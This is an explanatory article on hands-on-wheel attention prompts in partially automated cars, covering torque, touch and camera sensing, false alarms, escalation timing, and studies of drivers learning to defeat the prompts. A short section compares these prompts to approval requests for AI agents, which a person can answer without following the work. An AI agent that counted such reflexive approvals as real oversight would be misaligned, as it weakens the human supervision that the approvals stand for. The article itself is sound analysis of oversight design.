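# Hands-on-wheel prompts in driver-assistance systems, how drivers defeat them, and what they teach about human confirmation of AI agents

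## What partial automation leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation is driver assistance in which a car controls both its steering and its speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies it as Level 2 on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Carmakers began selling Level 2 cars in the mid-2010s, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Because the driver may have little to do for long stretches, most of these systems include an attention check, a recurring test by which the software infers that someone is still supervising. For years the usual check was a hands-on prompt, which drivers call a nag. It is a message telling the driver to put a little turning force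 on the steering wheel.

At Level 2 the person is still the driver, even when the car is doing all the physical work. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, reproduces SAE's wording: you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, shortens this to "You Drive, You Monitor". Monitoring passes to the car only at Level 3, where the person may stop watching under certain conditions but must take over on request. A few models have offered Level 3 since 2021, but NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

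### Autopilot and its rivals

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), a filing with NHTSA, describes the driver as "the operator of the vehicle", who keeps both hands on the wheel, pays attention to the road and intervenes as needed.

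"As needed" covers many situations. Tesla warns in *Autosteer*, a page from an older Model S owner's manual, that the feature will not steer around an object that sticks partly into the lane and may not stop for one that blocks the lane completely. Worn lane markings, direct sunlight, hills, sharp curves and toll booths all make it less reliable. When Autosteer can no longer steer, the car chimes and displays "Take over immediately". An obstacle that the software has failed to detect triggers no such message, so the driver has to see it. Most of the driver's job at Level 2 is noticing, without any alert, what the automation has missed.

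Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), also drives on city streets, through intersections and around roundabouts, but it is still Level 2. An earlier edition of Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A later edition drops that instruction. Drivers must pay attention and be ready to take over, a cabin camera monitors whether they do, and the wheel prompt appears only when the camera lacks a clear view of their hands and arms. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports the same change from an owner who has used versions of the system since 2020. Autosteer, the simpler system, has the stricter requirement for hands, and a newer edition of Tesla's *Autosteer* still calls it a "hands-on assistance feature".

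General Motors and Ford also allow hands off the wheel, but only on particular roads. GM has sold its Super Cruise system since 2017, according to St. John and Householder's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026). GMC, GM's truck brand, tells owners in *Start Driving Hands-Free with Super Cruise Driver Assistance Technology* never to let go until a light bar on the steering wheel turns green, which happens only on compatible roads. Software tracks the driver's head position and gaze throughout. Some 2026 and 2027 models add a separate hands-on steering mode for other roads, so the rule about hands can change during a trip.

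Ford's BlueCruise works in a similar way on about 130,000 miles of mapped highway in the United States and Canada. Ford's *Designed for Trust* (2026) describes a driver-facing camera that checks gaze and head position, and contrasts it with systems that monitor only the force on the wheel. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* reports that Ford's next version will handle a highway trip from on-ramp to off-ramp, still under driver supervision. Both companies are aiming for "eyes-off" driving in 2028. Until then, all four systems give the driver the same duty to watch, but their software requires different evidence that the driver is watching.

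Product names have obscured what the driver must still do. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in marketing was misleading. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (California DMV, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. It had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving". The mixed message persists, however. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old with the fine print requiring that driver to watch the road, and points out that the people who most need such a system may be the least able to supervise it.

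Most of the official scrutiny comes from four other bodies:

- NHTSA sets US vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes at its own discretion and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce.
- The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs studies and rates vehicles, including their safeguards against inattention.
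- The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree on common vehicle rules, which many countries outside the United States apply.

### Why the car checks on the driver

Telling drivers to watch the road isn't enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that mostly works. Psychologists knew about this weakness decades before cars could steer themselves.

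The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator does the rest, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

One task left to the driver is watching the system. Vigilance experiments since 1950 have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Operators also don't monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time.

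Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. The operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation, and does so when something has gone wrong and the task calls for more skill than usual. Better automation gives operators less practice, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

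Researchers call over-trusting a reliable machine automation complacency. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* applies the idea to cars, saying that people relax after a fairly short period of diligent supervision and then react more slowly when a problem arises. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of the board's findings, lists complacency as a hazard even for the professional safety drivers of experimental self-driving cars, whose whole job is to watch. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* credits Bainbridge's earlier *Ironies of Automation* with predicting problems that have since led to accidents.

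Bainbridge's half-hour figure should not be applied directly to highway driving, because a driver sees much more through a windscreen than an operator sees on a quiet control panel. In other respects, drivers are worse off than plant operators. Some industrial processes can run for several minutes while the operator works out what has happened, whereas a driver may have a second or two. Most drivers also have no training in supervising an automated system.

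Users' accounts suggest that warnings are not enough to give drivers a realistic view of partial automation. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53 percent felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. The groups differed in age and sex and had seen different advertising, so the design of the systems may explain only part of the gap. But Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both required hands on the wheel essentially all the time, and their users still differed by 30 points, so a hands-on-wheel rule does not seem to be enough either.

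### One hands-on prompt

Suppose a driver is on a highway in an older Model S, with Autosteer running and both hands in their lap. After a while, a light starts flashing along the top of the instrument panel, and the message "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel" appears. The driver tugs the wheel firmly enough to register but too lightly to take over the steering. The message disappears and Autosteer continues. The driver could also have cleared the message by using the turn signal, or a button or scroll wheel on the steering wheel.

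If the driver does nothing, the light flashes faster and a chime sounds. This sequence of stronger warnings is called escalation. A driver who repeatedly ignores the prompts loses Autosteer for the rest of the drive, a penalty called a lockout. If the driver still does not start steering, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Several lockouts in a short period lead to a week's suspension.

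Around 40 percent of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users whom IIHS surveyed said the system had at some point switched off and would not come back on, although some of them had mistaken a brief interruption for a lockout. Most drivers who had received attention reminders called them helpful, including some who also found them annoying.

Tesla's message once read "Hold Steering Wheel". In a 2018 release note, reproduced by Not a Tesla App, the company changed it to "Apply light force to steering wheel" so that drivers would better understand how the car detects their hands and would see the alert less often. Presumably many of the people who got the old message were already holding the wheel. The car was measuring resistance to turning, and a hand lying still may offer too little of it. The system uses force on the wheel as a proxy for a hand, and the hand as a proxy for attention.

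### What an answered prompt can establish

An attention check might establish that the driver is present, responds to prompts, or understands the traffic and could take over. Supervision depends on that understanding, but presence and response are much easier to measure.

The simplest requirement is that the driver be present. A Tesla checks for a suitable driver in the seat and a buckled seat belt before FSD (Supervised) will start from park. The system disengages if the driver unbuckles or gets up, but a sleeping driver passes these checks.

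A hands-on prompt goes further because it requires a response, but a driver can tug the wheel while reading a phone. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industry. A traditional way to keep operators attentive to a steady process was to make them write a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Another common suggestion was to give operators more signals to deal with. Bainbridge warned against using artificial failures for this, since operators would stop trusting the machine. The hands-on prompt avoids that problem because it adds a signal without faking a fault, but the driver can respond to it without learning anything about the road. Force on the wheel also doesn't prove that anyone has responded, or even that anyone is there, because a weight can produce the same force.

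None of the four systems directly measures whether the driver understands what is happening on the road. A camera comes closer than a wheel sensor, because a driver who never looks at the road cannot know what is on it. But a driver who seems to be looking at the road may be looking at a phone in the same line of sight, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to require monitoring that can tell the difference. Even a driver who is watching the road may be thinking about something else, or may have just looked up and not yet worked out what the surrounding cars are doing.

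### The parallel with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, for example to edit files, run programs, send messages or make purchases. An approval request is a pause in which the agent asks a person to allow an action or to let the work continue. Hands-on-wheel prompts and approval requests both require a person to keep signalling so that the machine may continue. The signal, a tug on the wheel or a click on a button, takes almost no effort, whether or not the person has followed what the machine is doing.

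## Choosing what to measure

A car cannot measure attention directly, so its designer has to pick a proxy. Carmakers have used the turning force on the steering wheel, the touch of a hand on its rim, and the direction of the driver's head and eyes. The choice largely determines which attentive drivers get needless prompts and which inattentive drivers get none.

### Turning force on the wheel

In a car with electric power steering, a short bar in the steering column twists slightly when the driver's effort at the wheel meets resistance from the steering gear. A sensor measures the twist, and the power-steering computer uses this torque reading to set how much help to give. A hands-on-wheel check that uses the same reading needs little or no new hardware, which is presumably why so many carmakers started with it.

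During lane centring, a motor turns the steering and the wheel turns with it. A hand on the rim holds the wheel back slightly, which twists the torsion bar in the steering column, and the software registers a hand. According to an older Tesla manual, drivers can register their hands by lightly resisting the wheel as it turns or by turning it very lightly themselves. A single reading proves little, because a bump in the road can also twist the bar. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the UK transport department, explains that the software has to assess the resistance over a period of time before concluding that nobody is holding on, which delays the first warning.

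The sensor measures net turning force, not contact. When two hands rest evenly on either side of the wheel, their forces pull in opposite directions and cancel out. On a straight road the wheel hardly moves, so a still hand has nothing to resist. A knee, however, can supply the force the sensor detects.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports how often Autopilot alerted drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. The joint IIHS and MIT study filmed 14 people new to Autopilot for a month in Tesla Model 3s that relied on torque sensing. Where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel at the start of 52 percent of the alerts that never escalated (1,600 of 3,082) and 67 percent of those that did (31 of 46). In eight of the nine codable cases that ended in a lockout, the driver was touching the wheel when the first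 prompt appeared.

The 52 percent figure includes alerts that began with any touch of the wheel, even a hand lying on the rim without gripping it. The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80 percent in the first week to 43 percent in the fourth, as drivers let go more often. A driver who follows the instruction to hold the wheel may therefore get a higher proportion of mistaken prompts than the 52 percent average suggests.

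The 2021 Hyundai Santa Fe and the 2020 Tesla Model 3, both of which the American motoring organisation AAA tested for *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), relied on steering input alone. The Mercedes E-Class did too, until its 2021 model. Engadget's *Mercedes' new E-Class knows when you're holding the wheel* (2020) describes the old system as fairly easy to cheat, and notes that it made drivers move the wheel on long straights, where no steering was needed, just to keep the system running.

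### Touch on the rim

Capacitive sensing detects the hand itself. An electrode under the rim's covering holds a small electric charge, and a hand changes how much charge the electrode can hold because it conducts electricity. Electronics measure this change, and software compares it with a threshold to determine whether someone is touching the wheel.

The new E-Class has a two-zone sensor mat inside the rim, so the driver no longer has to steer to show that a hand is on the wheel (Automotive Industries, 2020). Some mats can also distinguish a full grasp from a palm or a fingertip. Carsten and colleagues cite one supplier's figure of less than half a second for this, and they recommend touch sensing over torque for detecting hands. *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection*, a Chalmers University thesis by Kudale and Zhou, describes touch sensing as widely adopted.

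Capacitive sensing costs more than torque sensing because the wheel needs an added mat, wiring and electronics, all of which can fail. In a service bulletin, Mercedes-Benz (2025) tells technicians to run both hands all the way round the rim and then read out the fault codes. All About Circuits, an electronics site, reports that most capacitive sensors fail when the driver wears gloves or the surface is damp, though it also describes a newer design intended to handle both.

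A touch sensor fixes the most common mistake of a torque sensor, failing to detect a hand that is on the wheel, but a hand on the wheel is still only a proxy for attention.

### Head and eye direction

A driver-monitoring camera usually sits behind the steering wheel or near the windscreen, facing the driver. Many use infrared light, which the driver cannot see. Software locates the face, estimates the angle of the head, finds the eyes and works out where they are pointing. It then assigns that direction to a region, such as the road ahead, a mirror, the instrument panel or the centre console. If the driver looks away from the road for too long, or glances away too often, the car issues a prompt. When the software cannot find the eyes, it may use the angle of the head instead.

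Super Cruise and BlueCruise had such a camera, as did the other carmaker-fitted hands-off systems that Carsten and colleagues identified, including Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0, a BMW traffic-jam system and one from Subaru. Tesla rejected eye tracking for a time, and Elon Musk defended that decision by calling the technology "ineffective" in a 2018 tweet cited in The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*. Tesla's later manual page *About Autopilot* describes a cabin camera in the rear-view mirror that monitors the driver's attentiveness.

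Systems that check the driver's eyes give prompts much earlier. When AAA's researchers looked down with their hands off the wheel, the two cars with driver-facing cameras prompted them about 50 seconds sooner, on average, than the two without.

Both of those cameras were infrared, and AAA found no notable difference between day and night. Low sun on the driver's face delayed the prompts modestly when the head faced forward and only the eyes pointed down. It made no significant difference when the whole head turned away, which is easier to detect. Darkness is more of a problem with an ordinary camera. Mueller and colleagues, who analysed video by eye, lost track of the driver's gaze in 1,229 of 3,786 non-escalating alerts, partly because of night-time footage and dark sunglasses. They lost track of the hands in only 704.

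Sunglasses can still hide a driver's eyes from the car's own camera. The software can then only track the head, and a driver whose head faces the road may be looking at a phone held low. The steering wheel can also block the camera's view. More cameras would help, but they add parts and computing, and Carsten and colleagues knew of no car on sale in 2023 that used several for this purpose.

A driver can also look at the road and take nothing in. A demanding phone call or a wandering mind tends to narrow a person's gaze to a small area straight ahead, so a distracted driver may score better on a simple measure of time spent looking at the road. According to Carsten and colleagues, carmakers told European regulators that current monitoring could not detect this kind of inattention. In *General Safety Regulation*, a study of monitoring for Level 3 and 4 cars, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021)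 had also found no technology that could track drowsiness or mental attention continuously and reliably.

Cameras also raise a privacy problem, because they record the driver's face and perhaps the passengers' as well, whereas a torque reading could have come from anybody. A carmaker can process the images inside the car and keep only the estimated direction of gaze, but drivers have to trust that it does. Some people will cover the lens or wear glasses that block eye tracking, either to protect their privacy or to avoid the check. If the software counts a missing face as inattention, it will repeatedly warn careful drivers who dislike being filmed, but if it doesn't, drivers can disable the check by covering the lens.

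### False alarms and misses

Whatever the sensor, the software detects only whether the expected signal is present. The driver may or may not be attentive in either case, so there are four combinations. The drivers in this table are using a car with torque sensing.

| | Signal present: no prompt | Signal absent: prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver attentive** | **Correct silence.** She is watching a lorry merge, and her grip slightly resists the wheel as the car follows a bend. | **False alarm.** He is watching the traffic on a straight road, with both hands resting evenly on the wheel. |
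| **Driver not attentive** | **Miss.** She is reading a message on her phone, and her knee is pressing against the wheel. | **Correct prompt.** He has let go of the wheel and turned to look for something on the back seat. |

The IIHS–MIT figure of 52 percent is not quite a false-alarm rate in this sense, because some of the drivers who were prompted with a hand on the wheel were surely looking at something other than the road. A count of alerts also can't reveal misses, since a miss produces no alert. To find misses, researchers would have to examine the stretches of driving without alerts.

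A designer can trade one error for the other. If the software counts a lighter force as a hand, fewer attentive drivers will get a prompt, but more vibrations and stray knees will pass as hands. Requiring a firmer force has the opposite effect. No threshold removes both errors, because an attentive driver with still hands can apply less force to the wheel than an inattentive driver with a restless knee.

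False alarms also accumulate because most drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a car checks 1,000 times, and the driver is attentive for 900 of those checks. If the wheel sensor wrongly reports no hand in 10 percent of the attentive cases and correctly triggers a prompt in 60 percent of the inattentive ones, the driver gets 90 false alarms and 60 correct prompts. These rates are invented, but they show how most prompts can be false alarms even when the sensor is right about attentive drivers nine times in ten.

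To a driver, a false alarm feels like being accused of breaking a rule they are following. In *Mercedes-Benz solves one of the most annoying driver-assist hassles*, Goreham complains that the warnings came on constantly with hands on the wheel in every brand his outlet had tested except Mercedes. Top Gear finds it annoying to have to wiggle the wheel on a dead-straight road. Electrek's *Tesla plans to remove a Full Self-Driving Beta driver monitoring feature* calls the wheel nag the worst part of Tesla's monitoring, for the same reason.

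The resentment matters for safety because it changes what drivers take the prompt to mean. A driver who was already watching the road learns only that a tug on the wheel clears the message. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), president David Harkey draws the lesson that people trained to think attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that. The same tug also clears the message when the driver is not watching.

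Owners rarely complain about misses because misses don't annoy them, so the pressure for change has come from investigators. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB listed the use of surrogate measures of driver engagement among its safety issues. At the hearing, it called wheel-touch monitoring a poor surrogate and recommended that carmakers find other ways to monitor attention, according to Fortune (2017). It repeated the criticism in 2020, after another fatal crash. It reasoned that a driver may handle the wheel "without visually assessing the environment", as quoted in The Drive.

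### One signal or two

Whether adding a camera to a wheel sensor improves the system depends on how the car combines their signals. It can prompt the driver whenever either signal of attention is missing, or only when both are.

The comparison of rules below uses the same 1,000 checks and adds a camera that wrongly flags 10 percent of attentive cases and misses 20 percent of inattentive ones. It assumes the two sensors make their mistakes independently.

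| When the car prompts | False alarms (900 attentive cases) | Misses (100 inattentive cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel signal missing | 90 | 40 |
| Camera signal missing | 90 | 20 |
| Either signal missing | 171 | 8 |
| Both signals missing | 9 | 52 |

Warning the driver when either signal is missing catches nearly all inattentive cases but nearly doubles the false alarms. Warning only when both are missing makes the car pleasant to drive, but it misses more than half of those cases. Real sensors would do worse than the table in one respect, because their mistakes are not independent. A driver who is lost in thought with a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road passes both checks, as does one who is deliberately trying to pass them.

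A designer can also keep one sensor as a backup, as Tesla now does with the wheel prompt in FSD (Supervised). Most attentive drivers then don't have to tug the wheel, but when the camera fails, the car has to rely on the wheel sensor, which provides weaker evidence.

The second condition can concern the road instead of the driver. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. People in their simulator drove manually while doing a distracting task on a laptop, with automation as a backup. For some drivers, the automation took over whenever they looked away too long. For others, it took over only if they looked away and the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. The extra condition cut the time under automated control from 56 percent to 17 percent. Among drivers who could see when the backup was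 active, average satisfaction rose from 3.9 to 6.3 out of 10.

The paper concludes that the change did not harm safety, since drivers spent no significantly greater share of time off the road. But drivers hit the test obstacles in 33 of 50 encounters with the extra condition and in 12 of 52 without it. The paper attributes most of the collisions in both groups to technical faults, or to drivers who tried to steer clear but could not regain control from the automation. That may be right, but then the experiment cannot show that reducing interventions did not harm safety.

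### What hands on the wheel are good for

Hands on the wheel are poor evidence of attention, but there are other reasons to require them, even when a good camera monitors the driver. A driver who has to swerve saves the time it takes to reach for the wheel. A hand on the wheel also cannot hold a phone, and Carsten and colleagues say that preventing this sort of distraction is the main purpose of the requirement. They conclude that hands-off driving makes inattention worse, though they concede that few studies have directly compared hands-on and hands-off driving.

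Another part of the simulator experiment by Cabrall and colleagues provides the best support among these studies. Twenty-six students supervised an automated car for under three minutes while doing the laptop task, half with a hand on the wheel and half with hands off. The automation drove straight at two obstacles, a fallen tree and later a stalled motorcycle. Ten of the 13 hands-off drivers did nothing about the tree, compared with two of the 13 who had a hand on the wheel. But the two groups were visually distracted about equally often, 76 and 74 percent of the time. Keeping a hand on the wheel seems to have helped people act without making them look at the road more.

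The finding is suggestive, but it rests almost entirely on how drivers responded to one fallen tree. The advantage had gone by the time they reached the motorcycle, which two drivers in each group ignored. Steering or braking before contact counted as a response, so a hand that happened to move the wheel might have counted too. The drivers also used a desktop simulator with a gaming wheel.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) found no such benefit on a test track. Seventy-six people supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while a safety driver in the back seat simulated highly reliable automation. Thirty of them had to keep their hands on the wheel. Then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a garbage bag or a balloon shaped like a car. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

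Nine of the 30 drivers with the hands-on requirement hit the object, as did 12 of the 46 without it. In the comparison of 30 drivers from each group, those with their hands on the wheel did not steer any earlier, even though they did not have to reach for it. They steered a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, against 1.58 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

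The drivers did differ in trust. All 21 who crashed said they had trusted the automation to handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. They answered after the event, so the crash may have influenced some of the answers. But nearly all the drivers had their eyes on the road for the final two seconds, so the crashes were not caused by a failure to look. Many of those who crashed were waiting for the car to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had already made this point in the title of their report on the same series of experiments, *Automation expectation mismatch: incorrect prediction despite eyes on threat and hands on wheel*.

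The two experiments can be reconciled because their drivers faced different problems. The simulator drivers were busy with another task, and a hand on the wheel may have reminded them that steering was still their job. The track drivers could see the obstacle but misjudged whether they or the car would deal with it, and holding the wheel doesn't correct that mistake. Pipkorn and colleagues allow that hands on the wheel might matter more if the car suddenly steered the wrong way, because the driver could counter it by reflex. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green, in which drivers who had ignored visual reminders coped better with a drifting car once the system required their hands on the wheel.

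There is a reasonable case for asking drivers to hold the wheel so that they are ready to steer, particularly where the likely failure is a sudden lurch or drift. A carmaker can accept that case without treating a hand on the wheel as evidence that the driver is watching the road. In everyday driving, people can easily hold the wheel while paying attention to something else. IIHS reports that one group of volunteers using a Volvo system that required hands on the wheel did something distracting for more than 30 percent of the time it was on.

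## Timing the prompts and deciding what follows silence

Besides choosing a sensor, the designer of an attention check has to decide how long the car waits before prompting the driver, what the driver must do to restart the wait, how warnings escalate if the driver doesn't respond, and what the car does if the driver never responds. Drivers get used to these settings within weeks, and some fit other activities around the prompts.

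### From the first prompt to the lockout

Designers trade annoyance against risk when they choose how long the car waits before the first prompt. If it prompts after two seconds, it will interrupt drivers who have let go of the wheel to adjust a sun visor, but if it waits a minute, a sleeping driver at 70 mph will travel more than a mile before the first prompt.

The reset rule matters just as much, because it sets how much unsupervised driving each answer allows. Autopilot's rule in the 2020 Model 3 was generous. Drivers could stop an alert by tugging the steering wheel, using the turn signal or turning a scroll wheel, which they also use to set their speed and operate the display. None of these required them to look up. Mueller and colleagues found that the new Autopilot users in the IIHS–MIT study ended 66 percent of their alerts by moving the steering wheel and 14 percent with a scroll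 wheel. For most of the rest, the video did not show what they had done. In 126 cases, a knee or another body part moved the steering wheel.

When no answer came, the alert escalated through up to four phases, which the researchers labelled A1 to A4.

| Phase | What the driver sees and hears | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | A small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message to apply slight turning force and a flashing blue light. No sound. | Up to about 15 seconds |
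| **A2** | The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and one short tone sounds. | Up to about 10 seconds |
| **A3** | The same red icon and message, with two short tones. | Passes rapidly into A4 |
| **A4** | A large red icon, a continuous tone and a message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive. The car slows down. | A3 and A4 together averaged about 9 seconds |

Escalating designs start gently because a sudden alarm might make a driver swerve or brake hard. They add sound because a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen. By that reasoning, Autopilot's silent first phase was weak. The Model 3's only display is a touchscreen beside the steering wheel, so a driver looking down at a phone might not have noticed the prompt until the first tone.

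The timing also varied with the driver's behaviour and the road. Some alerts left A1 in a fraction of a second, and three jumped straight from A1 to A4. Carmakers do not disclose the rules behind such jumps.

### What 14 new drivers learned

The 14 newcomers to Autopilot, twelve of them men, had an average age of 39. Each had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour of training on the road before taking the car home for the month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 attention reminders on 1,233 trips, about one reminder every three miles. About 98 percent of the reminders stayed at A1 and lasted three seconds on average. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

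The drivers' behaviour changed considerably between the first week and the fourth. The last four rows of the table cover only the alerts that stayed in A1 and the ten seconds before and after each one.

| Measure | Change from week 1 to week 4 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| A1-only alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | From 262 to 331, up 26% (15 to 38%) |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | From 4.2 to 1.5, down 64% (23 to 83%) |
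| Average length of an A1-only alert | From 3.45 to 3.08 seconds, down 0.37 (0.17 to 0.58) |
| Time with no hands on the wheel | Up 33 percentage points (30 to 36) |
| Time doing something unrelated to driving | Up 9 points (6 to 12) |
| Time looking down or over the shoulder | Up 9 points (7 to 11) |
| Time looking at the display | Down 8 points (6 to 10) |

So the drivers got better at preventing escalation while holding the wheel less and doing more non-driving activities. Most of the drop in alert length had happened by the second week.

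The shorter alerts only partly support the paper's conclusion that people learned to respond faster. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel when an alert began took 2.77 seconds to put one back in the first week and 2.81 seconds in the fourth. The gain may have come from drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, as they did in 80 percent of the first week's alerts. They may have needed a few days to work out that they had to tug the wheel. When drivers who began an alert with their hands off took both hands off again afterward, they did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

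These drivers saw more prompts as the month went on, and they may simply have learned that the first prompt was harmless. It made no noise, carried no penalty and usually left several seconds to respond, so they could treat it as a cue to tug the wheel and let go again. IIHS describes many of them as having mastered the timing of the reminders, and Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Atwood, Guo and Blanco in which people developed an internal timer for such reminders after fairly brief exposure. But a driver who had timed the prompt exactly could tug the wheel just before it was due and never see it.

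Around the alerts, drivers in week four spent less time than in week one looking at the display, which shows the car's speed and surroundings, and more time looking at their laps, the floor or the back seat, where they could learn nothing about the drive. The two changes nearly cancel, so drivers may have been watching the road about as much in week four as in week one.

The prompt also took drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before an A1-only alert, 56 percent during it, and 74 percent afterwards. The share of time they spent looking at the display rose from 12 percent before the alert to 32 percent during it. This distraction is small at one prompt every three miles, but each extra prompt adds to it.

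The study shows what happened to these drivers better than it shows why. They were getting used to the car and to Autopilot at the same time, nobody drove a version without prompts for comparison, and Tesla's software went through a dozen versions during the study. The behavioural measures come only from the seconds around alerts, so they leave out any distraction that the torque sensor missed. The researchers also had no usable glance data for 42 of the 72 escalated alerts. A month may be too short to show how people behave once the novelty has worn off.

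### Hands on the wheel, phone in the other hand

A companion study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also relied on torque sensing, makes it harder to attribute the pattern to Tesla alone. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks.

Volvo changed the software twice during the research, so the drivers fell into three groups. The first drove the original version, and the second drove with lane centring that stayed on more continuously. The third also had a new warning whose icon turned from amber to red as its tones became more urgent.

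All three groups did more visual-manual tasks, such as handling a phone or eating, with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups this got worse in the second half of the month. The third group, which had the stronger warnings, was highly distracted from the start.

That does not mean the stronger warnings backfired. The researchers had recruited the third group for heavier highway driving, and the group's training had emphasized the benefits of the automation. Nine people are too few to separate these influences. But the update did not solve the problem.

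Across all of the third group's highway driving, with and without assistance, drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.7 percent of the time and were doing a visual-manual task 22.6 percent of the time. The researchers counted steering with a knee or leg as hands on, so the first figure slightly understates how often drivers had both hands off the wheel. But a better hands-on prompt could have caught very little of the distraction, because the drivers almost always had a hand on the wheel already.

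### Watching the road for one second in 33

A driver can comply with prompts without supervising the car. Suppose a car shows a prompt 30 seconds after the driver's last response. The driver reads a phone until the prompt appears, then spends three seconds responding, including a one-second glance at the road and a tug on the wheel. The timer restarts, and the driver goes back to the phone.

The driver watches the road for one second of each 33-second cycle. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres per second, so it travels roughly a kilometre between glances. No warning escalates, and the car's records show a quick response to every prompt for the whole journey.

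None of the study's drivers is known to have been this inattentive, and their prompts were much further apart. But the example shows why answering prompts should not be confused with watching the road, since the driver answers 100 percent of the prompts while watching the road 3 percent of the time.

The designer could change the timing. The table below applies four rules to the same driver, who always responds in the same way. The last column is for a driver who takes just as long to respond but never stops watching the road.

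| When the prompt appears | Time between glances | Distance at 70 mph | Time watching the road | Prompts per hour | Prompts per hour for an attentive driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds after the last answer | 32 s | 1,000 m | 3% | 109 | 109 |
| 10 seconds after the last answer | 12 s | 375 m | 8% | 277 | 277 |
| At random, 10 to 50 seconds after the last answer | 12 to 52 s | 375 to 1,630 m | 3% | 109 | 109 |
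| After 5 seconds of looking away | 7 s | 220 m | 13% | 450 | 0 |

Cutting the wait to ten seconds would produce about two and a half times as many prompts, but an inattentive driver would still watch the road less than a tenth of the time. The extra prompts would also annoy attentive drivers, who would have a message on the screen for three seconds in every 13. If the message drew their eyes away as much as Autopilot's did, the share of time they spend watching the road would fall by about five percentage points.

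Random timing does not stop a driver who waits for each prompt and then responds, since that driver has no need to predict it. It only hinders someone who tugs the wheel early to keep the prompt from appearing. To be sure of preventing it, that person would have to tug at least every ten seconds, but could still do so without looking up. Random timing also lengthens the longest gap between prompts, and an attentive driver may find prompts more irritating when they follow no pattern.

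Prompts triggered by behaviour do much better, because the clock runs only while the driver looks away. An inattentive driver gets a prompt every eight seconds, which few people would put up with for long. An attentive driver gets none, though in practice this requires a camera that makes no mistakes. Drivers can also get around the rule by glancing back at the road just long enough to reset the timer.

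AAA (2022) found that test drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the time in cars that monitored them directly as in cars that relied on the steering wheel. The drivers followed a script that had them look away until the car alerted them, so the result reflects how soon and how often each car did so. Ordinary drivers might comply less with the alerts.

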